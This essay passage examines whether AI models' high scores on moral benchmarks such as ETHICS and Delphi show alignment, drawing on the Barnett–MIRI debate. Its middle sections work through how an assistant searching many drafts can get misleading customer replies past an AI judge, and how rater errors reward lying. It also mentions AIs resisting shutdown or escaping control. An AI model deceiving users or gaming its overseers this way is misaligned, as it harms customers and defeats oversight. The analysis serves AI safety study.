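Arbital also explains why good answers on a moral test might not carry over to new problems. Factual reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and an AI that learns it from one set of factual problems can use it on very different ones. If morality has no such core, an AI that judges a small, varied set of cases well may go wrong on the next case that is unlike them. Arbital even recommends suspicion of an AI whose correct moral answers have no apparent source, since it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. Language models' answers have a more innocent explanation, which is that these models train on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. But that explanation also gives little assurance about cases that people have never written about.

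### Barnett's case and the replies

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic because of its progress on the *value identification problem*, the problem of producing a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understood human values might not solve this problem, because it could lie or stay silent. GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, so Barnett thought it was on the way to a solution about as good as an average person's judgment. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI's researchers had predicted AI would fail to understand them.

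Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, as evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out everything else Mickey cared about. A year after his post, Barnett restated his point in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he said, many people who worried about AI expected it to pursue a stated goal in a rigidly literal way, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

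Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and they have no reliable method for that. Getting it into the AI's predictions is much easier, he thought, but doesn't give the AI the right preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball-bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful parts if anyone could build the machine. Soares had made the same point in a remark Barnett quotes: "the hard bit is in making it care".

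Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked what anyone could do with GPT-4's good answers. He argued that a programmer could write "ask GPT-4 what's good" into a powerful AI as easily as "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers", and nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem. Other participants answered that a stranger on the phone would be too slow and would lack context, while developers can build a language model into the system that needs its advice. One suggested requiring an AI to reason in text that people can read. These are real advantages, but they help only if the advice and the text stay trustworthy even when a more capable system would achieve its own goals better without them.

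One participant also questioned the distinction between predicting and preferring, asking how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but said the difficulty is making powerful AIs care about them *robustly*, meaning without competing aims, in situations unlike the training data, and under far more optimisation. This objection is more useful than a flat denial that models care, because people can test it. Kovarik says he would become more optimistic if developers could, without extra filters, make models that nobody can trick into dropping their safeguards.

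Each side can find support in the older texts. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares learning values to learning to recognise cats. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out pictures of cats, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and MIRI hoped a system could learn values in a similar way. So MIRI was not claiming that machines could never learn human values. But Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", whereas extracting everyday preferences now takes only a short question. In a later review of Barnett's post, a reader recalled a general belief in 2007 that nobody could get human values into a convenient form without first building a superintelligence, which would kill everyone. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2024, Yudkowsky denies that the essay was ever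 about what an AI could or couldn't predict.

Barnett says that the current arguments matter far more than who was right ten years ago. His evidence shows that a machine can give ordinary moral verdicts when asked. The replies to him are about whether a much more powerful machine would act on such verdicts, which GPT-4's answers don't show.

The worry about literal-minded genies also remains. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) warns that an AI agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation, or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. These cases are imagined, and a current model would surely answer, if asked, that the user wanted neither. But an agent has to make such judgments unprompted wherever a request leaves something open, and a complicated request may do so in hundreds of places.

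### Five steps from a score to alignment

To get from a high agreement score to the conclusion that a powerful AI is aligned, someone would have to establish roughly the following:

1. The model predicts most people's verdicts on clear cases.
2. It also predicts them on new and contested cases.
3. It represents people's reflective values, not just their quick verdicts.
4. Those values move it to act.
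5. Its judgment and conduct stay reliable when a powerful search is looking for ways around them.

A high agreement score is direct evidence that a model judges clear moral cases as most annotators do. Even a small model can judge a single case correctly. BERT-base, which predates modern chatbots, correctly judged an ETHICS scenario that alludes to the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. This doesn't show that a powerful AI built on BERT-base would avoid that kind of destruction.

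A high score is partial evidence that a model will judge new cases well. A model that does well on held-out items will probably do well on other items that similar crowdworkers might write. But filtering for agreement removes most contested cases, and few crowdworkers write about situations that nobody has ever been in. According to Arbital, those are the situations in which a model's verdicts are likely to stop being good.

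A score can't show that a model has learned reflective values, because the labels don't record which verdicts would survive reflection. It may even reward the wrong thing. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses Yudkowsky's warning that human raters make systematic errors, so an AI that learns to predict their ratings perfectly also learns to predict their mistakes. If raters scored the plant-care assistant's replies without seeing the watering records, they might well prefer a confident, sympathetic message about the heatwave to an awkward admission of fault. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove this preference, and an assistant that maximised their ratings would learn to lie well.

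Barnett would say that he doesn't need reflective values. He thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgment, and argues that MIRI's own examples never required it, since anyone can see what is wrong with the outcome in the exploding building example. This reply is fair for most purposes, but it is weaker for an AI whose decisions people could not reverse, because an AI given a society's present moral views would also be given its present mistakes.

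The studies of conduct described earlier give little reason to rely on a score to tell whether values move a model to act. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the hard part of alignment, and they would presumably have predicted high scores on moral tests from any sufficiently capable system, aligned or not. If so, a high score isn't evidence against their view, though a score that stayed low as models became more capable would have surprised them.

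A high score gives no support to the claim about search. Researchers fix the items of an ordinary test in advance, and don't choose them because they fool the model being tested. The hard test set in ETHICS comes closest to being an exception, but the search behind it was mild. Researchers only looked through a fixed pool of honestly written items for ones that had fooled two small models.

### What search does to a good judge

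Suppose one AI proposes plans and another, the judge, screens them. The judge wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad plans, and its errors are independent of one another. The chance that it approves at least one of $n$ bad plans is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is 1 per cent for a single bad plan, 63 per cent for 100 and over 99 per cent for 500.

A bad plan that the judge approves does harm only if somebody carries it out, and search makes this much more likely. Imagine that the plant-care assistant drafts 1,000 replies to a customer whose plants died because an employee forgot them. In 900 drafts it admits the mistake, and in the other 100 it misleads the customer. The judge approves all the honest drafts and, on average, one of the misleading ones. That is one error in 1,000, so its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. If the assistant picked an approved draft at random, it would mislead the customer about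 one time in 900.

But the company wants to keep refunds down, so the assistant sends whichever approved draft is most likely to avoid one. An admission of fault nearly always leads to a refund, so the assistant will choose any misleading draft that gets past the judge over all 900 honest ones. As a result, the customer receives a misleading reply 63 per cent of the time. With 500 misleading drafts, this would happen over 99 per cent of the time, even though the judge is still right about 99 per cent of the bad drafts and all the good ones.

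By generating many drafts and preferring those that avoid refunds, the assistant can deceive the judge without intending to. The judge correctly passes the honest drafts, but they do worse on the company's target, so a misleading draft can be selected if the judge mistakenly passes it.

The same thing happens when the judge gives marks instead of approving or rejecting. Suppose many plans are all worth 50 points, and the judge's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The top mark will average about 75 among 100 plans and about 89 among 10,000. The winner is no better than the rest and comes first only because of the judge's error. If the plans differ in quality, the winner will usually be better than average, but its mark will still tend to be too high, and more so the more plans the judge marks.

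In practice, the judge's errors are seldom independent. If the 100 misleading drafts are nearly identical, the judge will tend to approve or reject them together, and the chance that any gets through could be as low as 1 per cent. But a search can also exploit a consistent error. The judge might reliably miss statements that are true but misleading, such as "It was thirty-four degrees last week." Once the assistant has found one such reply that passes, it can write the next hundred the same way, and nearly all of them will pass.

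A second judge would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. The two would then both approve only one bad plan in 10,000, and the chance that at least one of 500 bad plans would get past both would fall from over 99 per cent to about 5 per cent. But the errors of two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to be that independent, because the leading models agreed closely with one another in the study by Machidon and colleagues.

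An error rate of 1 per cent is also not especially pessimistic. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved 1 of 172 cheats. A single error can't establish the rate, but if it held and errors were independent, there would be about a 44 per cent chance that at least one of 100 bad submissions got through. The company could also reduce the risk by letting the assistant write only one draft, no longer rewarding it for avoiding refunds, or having a person investigate when the judge rejects dozens of drafts for the same customer, which is a strong sign that something is wrong.

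### Early failures on extreme cases

A search through many possible plans will find some unlike anything in the judge's training data. Early moral predictors made some of their strangest mistakes on cases like these.

For the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to score how pleasant each scenario was. It ranked 79.5 per cent of the pairs in the ordinary test correctly, but it gave "Everyone on Earth died" a higher score than "I got into a severe car accident". Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as insensitivity to scope, meaning that the model's scores did not change enough with the number of people affected. Workers had ranked the training scenarios by how pleasant they were for the person in them. A sentence about everyone on Earth has no such person, so the model was probably extrapolating well beyond its training data.

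The model also misjudged outcomes that weren't catastrophes. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. It scored a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. An optimiser that used this model to choose between prizes would take $100,000 over $101,101, and one that could choose its own descriptions could raise a cup's score by calling it half full instead of half empty.

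Delphi, which approved of genocide if it created jobs, had a similar gap in its training. Jiang and colleagues report that trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good" were underrepresented in the Norm Bank. A system trained on thousands of verdicts about helping people find work, and very few about genocide for a good cause, may give too much weight to the jobs. Delphi-Hybrid, their version with ten fixed moral rules, was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on strongly charged queries that had caused trouble in the public demonstration, but 2.0 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank. Someone choosing between the two systems by their Norm Bank scores would have picked the one that was worse on the charged queries.

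These failures come from RoBERTa-large, which dates from 2019, and Delphi, which dates from 2021. A leading model of 2026 would be very unlikely to prefer the end of humanity to a car crash, or to approve of genocide because it creates jobs. Both examples are also famous enough by now to appear in training data, so a correct answer to them would prove little.

Models from 2025 and 2026 fail in less absurd ways, but rewording and irrelevant emotional material can still change their judgments. This matters for the argument about search because an AI optimizing for a judge's approval can usually choose how to describe its plan, so it could try different wordings until the judge agrees. A good test of extreme cases would use a program to search for harmful plans that the judge approves, show the results to people, and count how many attempts each failure took. Researchers would learn far more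 from that count than from another thousand items written by crowdworkers.

### When acceptable conduct is enough

The best case for agreement scores is that they show ordinary norms are not too complex for a machine to learn. This was an open question in 2020, when Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that it was not obvious whether training on language would give a model much understanding of how things *ought* to be, as opposed to how they are. Models now predict most people's verdicts on thousands of everyday cases, including exceptions about sick dogs and surprise parties that nobody had to write down. Barnett concludes that the complexity of value mainly shows that an AI must learn human values instead of having programmers write them in by hand. MIRI's 2017 agenda takes the same position on this point, at least.

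That knowledge has practical uses even if it doesn't motivate the model. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences from those that another model had proposed for a story. Human raters judged the stories 12.1 to 30.5 per cent better for their effects on the characters than stories written by the strongest alternative methods, with no loss in writing quality. Delphi has well-known flaws, but here it chose among a small number of ordinary sentences, and the model that wrote them was not optimized to score well with Delphi.

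Some purposes may also require much less than a full set of human values. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that the motivations that matter most for safety are those that lead an AI to reject options for "rogue behavior", such as escaping human control. These motivations apply to actions and not to long-term outcomes, so the AI doesn't have to want the same future as people do. They also don't need to closely resemble human motives, provided they make the AI act safely on every dangerous input it actually meets. An AI that reliably refuses to deceive or overpower anyone could lack the human dislike of repetition and still be safe to use, because it would never try to rearrange the universe to suit its own tastes.

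Yudkowsky's minimum for alignment is not a very demanding standard of moral judgment. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he explains that by alignment he means an AI that does not kill literally everyone, rather than one that gives good answers to dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. He thinks current techniques won't produce such an AI. Every leading model can identify killing everyone as wrong, so his disagreement with the optimists can't be about that ability.

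Yudkowsky also doubts that people's examples teach an AI the values it most needs for safety. In the discussion of Barnett's post, he names *corrigibility*, roughly a willingness to let people correct or switch off the AI, and *low impact*, the avoidance of large side effects. He says the training data lacks these values because humans don't have them. Another participant objected that people write about both, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what people ask. A model can learn a concept from descriptions of it, so the objection seems right that a model could come to understand these values. But the commonsense items in ETHICS are about what human narrators did to other people. A model could match every label on them and still resist being switched off, since none of these items covers how an AI should respond to that.

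How useful a score is as evidence therefore depends on the AI's job. Some assistants write one reply at a time, can't do much damage, and work for people who read their messages and can undo their mistakes. A good grasp of ordinary norms covers a large part of what such an assistant needs to know, and trial conversations can show whether it acts on those norms. An AI that searches through millions of plans and can carry them out before anyone can object needs a judge that is reliable even on the worst of those plans. Its developers would learn almost nothing about that reliability from its score on the short everyday scenarios in ETHICS.
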